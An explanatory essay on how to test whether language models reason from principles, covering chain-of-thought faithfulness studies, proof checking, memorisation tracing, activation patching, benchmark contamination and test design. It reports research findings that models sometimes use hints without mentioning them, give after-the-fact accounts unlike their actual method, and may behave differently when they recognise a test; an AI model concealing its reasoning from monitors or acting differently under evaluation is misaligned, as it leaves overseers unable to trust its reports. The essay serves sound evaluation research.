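A model can follow a hint such as "the answer is B" without writing out any reasoning. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) that chains of thought are more informative when a model needs them. Testers gave models mathematics problems that were too hard for them, along with clues that took work to decode. One clue gave the answer as 4,002 plus the number of characters in a line of filler text. The line has 54 characters, so the answer is 4,056.

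METR examined 21,272 runs in which a model needed written steps to use the clue. The model plausibly neither showed its working nor mentioned the clue in only three of them. This standard is weaker than the one in the hint tests, because a chain of thought that works through the clue correctly would meet it even while claiming to have seen the numbers in a dream. The testers also had to use an unnatural prompt, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise ignored most clues.

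A larger test from October 2026 mostly supports METR's argument. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, gave 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, simple hints and hints that required a calculation. All the models sometimes followed simple hints, often without mentioning them. With the harder hints, most models chose the hinted option without mentioning the hint only about as often as they chose that option when given no hint. The experiment can't show whether a model that ignored a harder hint couldn't decode it or decided not to use it.

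Models also differ in how much they need written steps. On multi-digit multiplication, writing steps raised GPT-5.5's accuracy by 44 to 56 percentage points but Opus 4.8's by at most 12. A problem that requires written steps from one model may therefore not require them from another.

I think METR's argument is strongest for deriving an answer and weakest for selecting a principle, because a long calculation needs written steps and a choice between two laws may not. In the problem of the block falling onto a spring, a model might choose conservation of energy just because the text mentions a height. It could then write "there is no friction, so energy is conserved" and solve the equation correctly. The algebra would show how the model reached its answer, but the stated reason would not be why it chose the law. A tester could expose this by adding friction to the problem and checking whether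 the model still sets the two energies equal.

### Grading proofs line by line

In some tasks, the written steps are themselves the answer, so a tester can grade them without asking whether they produced something else. PROOFGRID consists of 15 tasks in which models write, check or complete proofs, and Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs with Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, used it to test 24 models. The statements are abstract, so factual knowledge doesn't help. A very simple proof might go:

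1. If A, then B (given).
2. If B, then C (given).
3. Suppose A.
4. Then B, from lines 1 and 3.
5. Then C, from lines 2 and 4.
6. So if A, then C.

A program checks each line against the rules of the proof language. It tolerates small slips in notation and reports the first substantive error. For example, if a proof infers "A" from "if A, then B" and "B", the program would report an error at that line, even if the proof's final line is true.

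When whole proofs were scored, models with similar results on another test differed widely in score. On one proof-writing task, GPT-4.1 scored 35%, DeepSeek 3.1 49% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 94%. These 2025 models scored within four points of one another on a 500-problem version of MATH.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou also found that models often made a faulty inference in a proof but rejected the same inference when shown it on its own. They measure this with an Epistemic Stability Index, which compares a model's proofs with its separate judgements of the same inferences. A model that rejects the faulty inference in isolation seems to have the relevant competence, so its error in the proof looks more like a limit on performance. A valid proof shows that the model can produce steps that follow the rules, but not how it found them.

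### Tracing memorised phrases

Validity checks can locate an error without explaining it. In *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) try to trace errors made by OLMo 2, an open model, to its training text, which anyone can search.

In one example, the model had to count how often "pitanga" occurs in a list. The correct answer is six, but the model wrote "appearing 5 times". Their method, STIM, scores the token "5" as follows:

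1. Find the longest run of text just before "5" that also comes before "5" somewhere in the training data.
2. List the 20 tokens that the model considered most likely at this point.
3. Count how often each of them follows the same run of text in the training data.
4. Calculate how closely the ranking by probability matches the ranking by count.

Suppose the model ranks only four candidates, in the order 5, 6, 4, 7, and their training counts are 900, 400, 500 and 100. Ranking them by count swaps only 6 and 4, so the rank correlation is 1 − (6 × 2)/(4 × 15) = 0.8. The actual score for "5" was 0.81. STIM also calculates scores for associations with words in the question (0.03 here) and with earlier parts of the response (0.24), and treats the highest of the three as the main source.

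The immediately preceding text was the main source for up to 67% of wrong tokens. If the scores were random, however, each of the three sources would still come first about a third of the time. A high score also doesn't rule out reasoning, since both the training text and the rules of arithmetic favour 4 after "2 + 2 =". STIM is therefore more useful for explaining errors, where the familiar phrase and the correct answer differ, than for deciding how a model reached a correct answer.

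### Reading and changing internal activity

As a language model processes text, each layer of its network produces lists of numbers called activations. A *probe* is a small program that learns to predict something, such as the model's final answer, from these numbers. In *activation patching*, researchers copy activations from one run into another to see whether the output changes.

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes of two large reasoning models' internal activity could identify their final answers well before the written text revealed them, especially on easy MMLU questions. Stopping a model once the probe was confident cut token use by up to 80% on MMLU, with similar accuracy, but by only up to 30% on hard GPQA questions. So on easy questions, the models wrote much of their reasoning after settling on an answer.

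A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. Jia and Mu could predict from Gemma's activations whether it would follow a wrong step, but shifting the activations in the corresponding direction mostly failed to change its behavior.

Patching directly tests whether a model uses a step it has written. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, applied it to chains of simple facts about invented names. In an example with ordinary names, a model reads that Ann's boss is Ben, Ben's boss is Carl and Dan's boss is Eve, and must name the boss of Ann's boss. It writes "Step 1: Ben" and answers "Carl". In a second run, Ann's boss is Dan, so the model writes "Step 1: Dan" and answers "Eve". The researchers then repeat the first run with the same text, but replace the activations at "Ben" with those at "Dan" from the second run. If the model now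 answers "Eve", it is using the content of that step.

When Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane patched the internal activity at the written step, the small model Qwen3-4B gave the predicted new answer 76.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% when they patched random positions. When they edited the text of the step instead, the model gave that answer 88.2% of the time. They conclude that text edits overstate how much the answers depend on the written steps. The gap may partly come from the method, because a patch changes one layer while an edit changes them all. Even patching the original fact in the prompt produced the new answer only 83% of the time.

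An even smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, used its written steps less as problems grew longer. The rate fell from 68.4% on problems with two steps to 29.7% on those with six. Jia and Mu found the opposite, that written steps mattered more on harder tasks, so neither pattern seems to hold for all models and tasks.

### A general algorithm or many partial ones

Patching a step shows whether the model used it, but not what procedure connects the steps. Researchers have reconstructed whole procedures mainly for simple arithmetic. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied a tiny transformer that had learned to add modulo 113, where numbers start again at 0 after 112. It trained on 30% of the possible pairs of numbers and eventually learned to add the rest correctly.

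It did this by turning numbers into angles. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. Together they make 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, or 2 o'clock, and 9 + 5 is indeed 2 on such a clock. The network worked with the sines and cosines of such angles and combined them with identities such as

cos(*α* + *β*) = cos *α* cos *β* − sin *α* sin *β*

The researchers tested this account by removing parts of the network's activity. The network failed when they removed the parts used in the proposed procedure, but still worked when they removed the others. This is good evidence that the network uses one procedure for every pair, although the task covered only 113 numbers.

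Language models that learn arithmetic from ordinary text seem to work differently. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues (2024) found that several of them rely on a "bag of heuristics". Individual neurons respond to simple patterns, such as a result between 150 and 180, and make answers that fit the pattern more likely. Many of these neurons together usually favour the right answer, though none solves the sum alone. A similarly large collection of narrow methods could also explain high benchmark scores.

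In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the size of the sum, while another worked out its last digit from the 6 and the 9. If the estimate is between 88 and 97, for example, only 95 ends in 5. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the standard method taught in school, which involves carrying the 1.

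That explanation is valid but unfaithful. However, the model gave it after answering, so it is weak evidence about the steps a model writes before it answers. The actual method also wasn't pure pattern matching, because it used the general principle that the last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the numbers, and only the estimate was approximate.

### What internal evidence can settle

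Internal evidence can distinguish procedures that give the same answers. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues (2023) found that small changes to a network's design can lead it to learn a different procedure for modular addition. If two such networks answer correctly for every possible pair of numbers, researchers can still tell them apart by examining their activations, though not by asking more questions.

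Studying a model's internal activity can also suggest better test questions. Someone who forgets to carry when adding 36 and 59 will answer 85 instead of 95. A model that combines an estimate with a last digit will also answer 85 if its estimate is ten too low, but it will answer 105 if the estimate is ten too high. Errors in both directions would therefore point to estimation, and a tester could look for them without access to the model's activations.

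So far, the most complete accounts cover tiny networks or very simple tasks. Jia and Mu note that tracing circuits in a language model takes a lot of work and remains limited to individual examples. None of these studies traces how a model chooses between conservation of energy and a balance of forces. Outside researchers usually cannot see the activations of leading models, which is one reason Nwadike and colleagues prefer written steps.

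Even a complete trace would need interpretation. Researchers might call Claude's method for 36 + 59 a shortcut because it relies on an estimate, or an algorithm because it gives the right answer whenever the estimate is close enough. Both descriptions fit the same activations, so a tester would still have to find out how large the numbers can get before the method fails.

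## What makes these tests hard to build and keep valid?

To find out where a model's method fails, a tester needs items that the model has not seen, that have correct answers, and that can't easily be solved without applying the principle. Each condition is hard to meet, and several well-known tests have failed to meet at least one.

### Contamination

A test is contaminated when its items, or close copies of them, appear in a model's training data. The most direct way to detect contamination is to search that data. *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) reports that 58.2% of the items in the Winograd Schema Challenge, a famous test of common sense, appear in RedPajama, a public collection of training text. But few developers publish their training data, and a search for matching text misses reworded items.

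Testers can also hide part of a question and ask the model to fill it in. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) compared this method with a web search, using 513 MMLU questions, nine from each subject. The web search flagged a question if the top results contained both the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences, which was true of 13.8% of the questions. Asking six models to supply a missing wrong option or a missing word flagged 72.5% on average.

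The higher figure probably overstates contamination, because a model can often guess the missing part. In the MMLU question about the thrown ball, a reader who sees the option "more than 9.8 m/s²" can guess that the hidden one is "less than 9.8 m/s²". The models exactly reproduced a wrong option only 14.2% of the time. Running the same test on newly written questions would show how often models succeed by guessing.

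Reddy M and Karmakar estimate that contamination raised MMLU scores by about four points. They calculated this gain rather than measuring it, multiplying the models' accuracy by the share of flagged questions and by a fixed 0.4 (0.74 × 0.138 × 0.4 ≈ 0.04). This formula gives four points even if the models did no better on flagged questions than on others. They also reworded 100 questions, and report the average drop in accuracy as 7.0 points in one table and 11.5 in another.

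DeepSeek-R1 scored only 29% on the original wording and never reproduced a hidden word or option exactly. The study attributes this to an unusual form of memorisation, but a fault in reading the model's answers seems more likely. The study shows that many MMLU questions are easy to find online, but not how much this has raised scores.

#### Freshly written twins

A third method is to write a new test that closely matches the old one and compare the scores. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) did this for GSM8K. People wrote 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, with similar numbers of steps and answers of similar size. In one, Lee buys six shares at $40 each and wants a total profit of $24, so he must sell them at $44 each.

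The researchers checked in several ways that the new GSM1k problems matched those in GSM8K. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five were right 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 problems from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k. The new problems were therefore no harder, and a drop in a model's score would need another explanation.

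Some models scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, while the leading ones lost little or nothing. Models that gave a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to lose more, which suggests they had partly memorised it. Even so, Phi-2, a small model that lost 6%, solved more than half of the new problems.

The leading models may have avoided a drop in score because their developers removed GSM8K from the training data, or because the models had learned to solve such problems in general. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family whose score didn't drop, and the company is unlikely to have removed the benchmark from the training data for that model alone.

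#### New items of a familiar type

GSM1k can show that a model does not depend on memorizing particular problems, but not that it reasons from a principle, because the new problems are the same type as the old ones. Nwadike and colleagues distinguish *test-data contamination*, in which the model was trained on the test items, from *task contamination*, in which it was trained on examples of the same task.

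A model trained on thousands of problems about buying and selling may have learned to divide the profit by the number of items and add the result to the purchase price. This gives the right answer for Lee's shares (40 + 24/6 = 44) and for any new problem that differs only in names and numbers. But if Lee first gives two of the shares away, he must recover $264 from the remaining four, so the right answer is $66, while the learned formula still gives $44.

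When developers have trained a model at scale on one type of test item, testers have to write new items that also change which facts matter or what follows from them.

### The Winograd Schema Challenge

The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge as an alternative to the Turing test. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, tell its history. Each item comes from a pair of sentences that differ in a word or two:

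- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too *large*.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too *small*.

The solver has to say what "it" refers to, which is the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second. Any strategy that ignores the changed word, such as choosing the nearest noun, gets one sentence right and the other wrong. The designers also tried to exclude pairs that word associations could solve. They rejected a sentence about a racecar passing a school bus "because it was going so fast", since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together.

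In 2016, the best of six systems in a competition scored 58% on a related set of pronoun problems, where guessing would give about 50%. By November 2019, a language model had reached 90.1% on the main set of 273 sentences, but few researchers concluded that machines now had common sense.

One reason was that the test still contained shortcuts. Human annotators found that 37 of the 273 sentences could be solved by word association. In one example, a tree falls through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired, where "it" is easily matched to the roof because people repair roofs, not trees.

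*Back to Square One* (Elazar, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) measured the problem with RoBERTa, a leading language model of the time. RoBERTa scored 89.7% on single sentences. It still scored 64.9% when it was given only the part with the pronoun, such as "because it is too large", which doesn't contain enough information to work out the answer.

They recommend giving credit only when a model gets both sentences of a pair right, which lowered RoBERTa's score to 79.4%. The two scores imply that RoBERTa made 28 errors across 136 pairs, never two in the same pair. In each of those 28 pairs, it must have chosen the same noun for both sentences despite the changed word, and scoring the sentences separately gave it half credit.

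RoBERTa had also trained on WinoGrande, a much larger collection of similar sentences. Without such training, and with stricter scoring, the popular models in the study did no better than chance. Elazar and colleagues argue that training examples should teach a model the format of a test, not the common sense the test is supposed to measure.

Kocijan and colleagues, some of whom helped create the challenge, conclude that they were wrong to assume that a machine would need common sense for any task where people use it. The challenge could not show whether the successful models had common sense, because its designers had not ruled out enough other ways of passing.

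Gevers and colleagues reworded WinoGrande sentences so that the missing noun came last, and every model they tested did worse. Llama 2 70B, for instance, fell from 78% to 70%. But they also changed the scoring, which may explain part of the drop. They scored the original sentences by comparing the probabilities the model gave to the words after the noun, and the new ones by comparing the probabilities of the nouns themselves.

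### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

The format of a test can also make a model look worse than it is. In June 2025, researchers at Apple published a study that many readers took as proof that reasoning models cannot reason. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles whose size they could increase without changing the rules:

- **Tower of Hanoi:** move a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a disc on a smaller one.
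- **Checker Jumping:** swap two rows of counters by sliding and jumping.
- **River Crossing:** take pairs of actors and agents across a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there.
- **Blocks World:** rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

Shojaee and colleagues tested reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on puzzles of increasing size, with 25 attempts at each size. The models solved small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. Near that point, they began to write less, although they were well below their output limits. Giving them the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi did not help. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

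#### Objections to the study

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that the Tower of Hanoi tested how much a model would write. To move *n* discs, a solver moves the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disc, and then moves the others on top of it. This takes 2*ⁿ* − 1 moves, so each extra disc roughly doubles the length of the answer. The table uses Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move. The last column shows how often a solver would finish without a mistake if it got 1% of moves wrong.

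| Discs | Moves | Tokens for the list of moves | Chance of no mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | Practically 0% |

The limit was 64,000 tokens, so no model could have listed every move for 15 discs. But Lawsen concedes that most models failed before nine discs, well below the limit. He suggests that they stopped early to avoid long answers, and cites one output that described the pattern and then gave this reason for stopping.

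The last column shows that occasional slips alone could also produce a collapse between five and ten discs. But slips at a constant rate don't explain everything, because Claude made its first mistake after more than 100 moves with ten discs but before move 50 with twelve.

Lawsen also asked several models for a program that would solve the puzzle with 15 discs. They nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran only a few trials. This shows that they could state the procedure, but it is weak evidence of reasoning because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise. It also left the derivation, the step where the models had failed, to a computer.

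His strongest objection is about River Crossing. With a boat that holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but Shojaee and colleagues included such puzzles and counted every attempt as a failure.

#### Later tests

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, with ten attempts at each size. For the Tower of Hanoi, the study asked for only a few moves at a time, so the model never had to write a long answer. The model still began to fail at around eight discs, so length does not fully explain the failures, although finding the next move from the middle of a solution may be harder than following the procedure from the start.

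The number of pairs in a River Crossing puzzle is a poor measure of its difficulty. In tests limited to solvable puzzles, Gemini reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four. This puzzle is easy because no pair ever has to split up. Two pairs cross, one pair returns to fetch the next, and everyone is across after 197 trips. Gemini had much more difficulty with four or five pairs and a boat for three, because few sequences of moves work.

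The unsolvable puzzles do not explain all the original failures, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed with just three pairs, which can cross in 11 moves. The study showed that the models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out long procedures in writing, but not that they lacked the principle behind those procedures. To separate the two, a tester should confirm that every puzzle has a solution, accept more than one form of answer, and work out how quickly occasional slips alone would lower the score.

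### Faulty answer keys

Errors are common in benchmarks, and unsolvable puzzles are an extreme case. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a revision of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of its problems, even though specialists had written them. Hard problems are especially prone to errors because few people can check the answers.

Errors in an answer key also favour memorisation. If 5% of the answers are wrong, a model that solves every problem correctly scores 95%, while one that has memorised the key scores 100%. A model that gives the same unusual wrong answer as the key has probably seen the key. Nwadike and colleagues note that correcting errors in benchmarks can change which model ranks first.

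The best-known remedy is to have someone else solve each problem without seeing the intended answer. GSM1k did this and discarded every problem on which the two answers differed. This left only 1,419 of the original 2,108 problems, even though they required only school arithmetic.

### Human baselines

Testing people on the same items shows whether the items are fair, but the result depends on who is tested. On HANS, for example, linguists did much better than online workers. It helps to test both people who know the principle and people who don't. If those who know it do badly, the items are probably unclear or require something else. If both groups do equally well, the items don't require the principle.

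Human scores can also help detect contamination. Shojaee and colleagues point out that people did better on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, while models did worse. The newer exam was apparently no harder, so the older problems may have been in the models' training data. The evidence is only suggestive because different students took the two exams, and the 2025 group may have been stronger.

### LLM judges

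Testers often use an LLM judge to grade answers that are explanations or moral arguments. Nwadike and colleagues treat these grades as weaker evidence than a mechanical check, such as running a program or verifying a proof.

A judge's mistakes can make differences between models look smaller than they are. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of good answers and 20% of bad ones. A model with 50% good answers then scores 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 55%, and one with 70% good answers scores 69%, so a true gap of 20 points shrinks to 14. The ranking can also be wrong if the judge is more lenient with some models, for example because it accepts long answers more often.

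Simple agreement with human graders can make a judge look better than it is. If 80% of answers are good, a judge that approves everything agrees with a perfect human grader 80% of the time. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

For the judge that approves everything, chance agreement is also 80%, so κ = 0. If a better judge agrees 85% of the time and also approves 80% of the answers, chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%, and κ is (0.85 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.53.

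Testers should have people grade a random sample of each model's answers without knowing which model wrote them, and report kappa for each model. Testers should also repeat the analysis with a different judge, because the models ranked differently under different grading methods in Young's study of hints.

### Sample size

Suppose a model answers 170 of 200 original items correctly (85%) and 160 of 200 changed items (80%). If the two sets are unrelated, the standard error of the five-point drop is

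√(0.85 × 0.15/200 + 0.80 × 0.20/200) ≈ 0.038

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, giving a drop of 5 ± 7.4 points. That range runs from a gain of 2.4 points to a loss of 12.4, so the result doesn't establish that the model got worse.

The test is more informative if each changed item is a version of an original one. What matters then is how many answers went from right to wrong (*b*) and from wrong to right (*c*). With *n* pairs, the standard error is

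√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*

| Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Drop | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 5 points | 1.4 to 8.6 |
| 20 | 10 | 5 points | −0.3 to 10.3 |

The same drop is significant in the first row but not in the second. If the sets are unrelated, a tester would need about 900 items in each for an 80% chance of detecting a true five-point drop from 85%. Fifty versions of the same problem don't count as 50 separate items, because a model that misunderstands one version will often misunderstand the rest.

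Detecting large differences takes far fewer items. Kocijan and colleagues point out that 100 Winograd sentences were plenty to distinguish the systems of 2011, which scored around 50%, from people, who scored around 95%. But small sets can mislead when many systems are tested. If ten systems guess at random on the 273 sentences, there is more than a one-in-three chance that the best will score above 55%.

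### Training towards the test

Once a test design is public, developers can generate thousands of similar items and train on them. Researchers foresaw this for the Winograd Schema Challenge. In 2011, Ed Hovy told one of its creators that a smart graduate student could probably find a way to solve it. Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the first system that performed much better than chance on the challenge.

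A model may score higher after such training because it has learned the principle, much as pupils learn arithmetic from exercises, or because it has learned a wider set of patterns that covers the new items. A gain is not necessarily cheating, since a model has to learn principles from something.

To tell these explanations apart, a tester needs items that the principle covers but the training items don't. Suppose a developer trains a model on additions in every base from 2 to 12. If the model has learned how carrying works, it should also be able to add in base 23, and to add 2 feet 9 inches to 3 feet 8 inches, which makes 6 feet 5 inches. A model that has learned a separate habit for each base will fail, at least in base 23. Success on both would be evidence that the model has learned a more general rule, although that rule would still have limits.

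Keeping the items secret makes this kind of training harder, but testing a model through its developer's servers sends the developer the questions. Zhang and colleagues therefore held back some problems that had passed all their checks and promised to publish the full test by June 2025. Secrecy protects the items better than the test's design, because someone can generate similar items from a published description.

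Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently than they would in ordinary use.

### A specification for a sound test

The following plan puts these remedies in order, using the example of testing whether a model can use conservation of energy. A 2 kg block slides from rest down a slope 5 metres high, and the solver must find its speed at the bottom. With gravity at 10 m/s², the block starts with 2 × 10 × 5 = 100 joules. On a smooth slope, all of it becomes energy of motion, so ½ × 2 × *v*² = 100 and *v* = 10 m/s.

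1. **State the principle and its scope.** The energy of motion at the bottom equals the starting energy minus whatever friction removes on the way down. The claim is that the model uses this rule in school mechanics problems.
2. **List the rival strategies.** A model might ignore friction because most textbook slopes are smooth. It might instead subtract any friction loss the problem mentions. It might also remember the answer to a published problem.
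3. **Write diagnostic items.** Each rival should give a wrong answer on at least one version:

| Version | Principle | Ignores friction | Subtracts any loss mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth slope | 10 m/s | 10 m/s | 10 m/s |
| Friction on the slope removes 36 joules | 8 m/s | 10 m/s | 8 m/s |
| Smooth slope, but friction on the floor beyond it removes 36 joules | 10 m/s | 10 m/s | 8 m/s |

   New heights and masses guard against remembered answers. The tester should write the items after the model's training has ended and keep them private.

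4. **Add controls.** Match the versions for length and arithmetic, and provide a calculator. Ask separately where the friction acts, to check that the model has understood the text. Have a second person solve every item without seeing the key.
5. **Test people.** Give the same items, time and tools to people who have studied energy and to people who have not.
6. **Fix the scoring in advance.** Give credit only if all three versions of a problem are right, and let a program compare the numbers. Accept any clear format. Choose the number of problems from the smallest difference that would matter, and report a confidence interval.
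7. **Say what would count against the claim.** For example, the tester could abandon it if the model gives a rival's answer on more than 10% of the diagnostic items while people who know the principle rarely do. She should also say what would count against the opposite claim, that the model only matches patterns. Consistent success on all three versions, including with objects and wording unlike any in the published problems, would be such a result.
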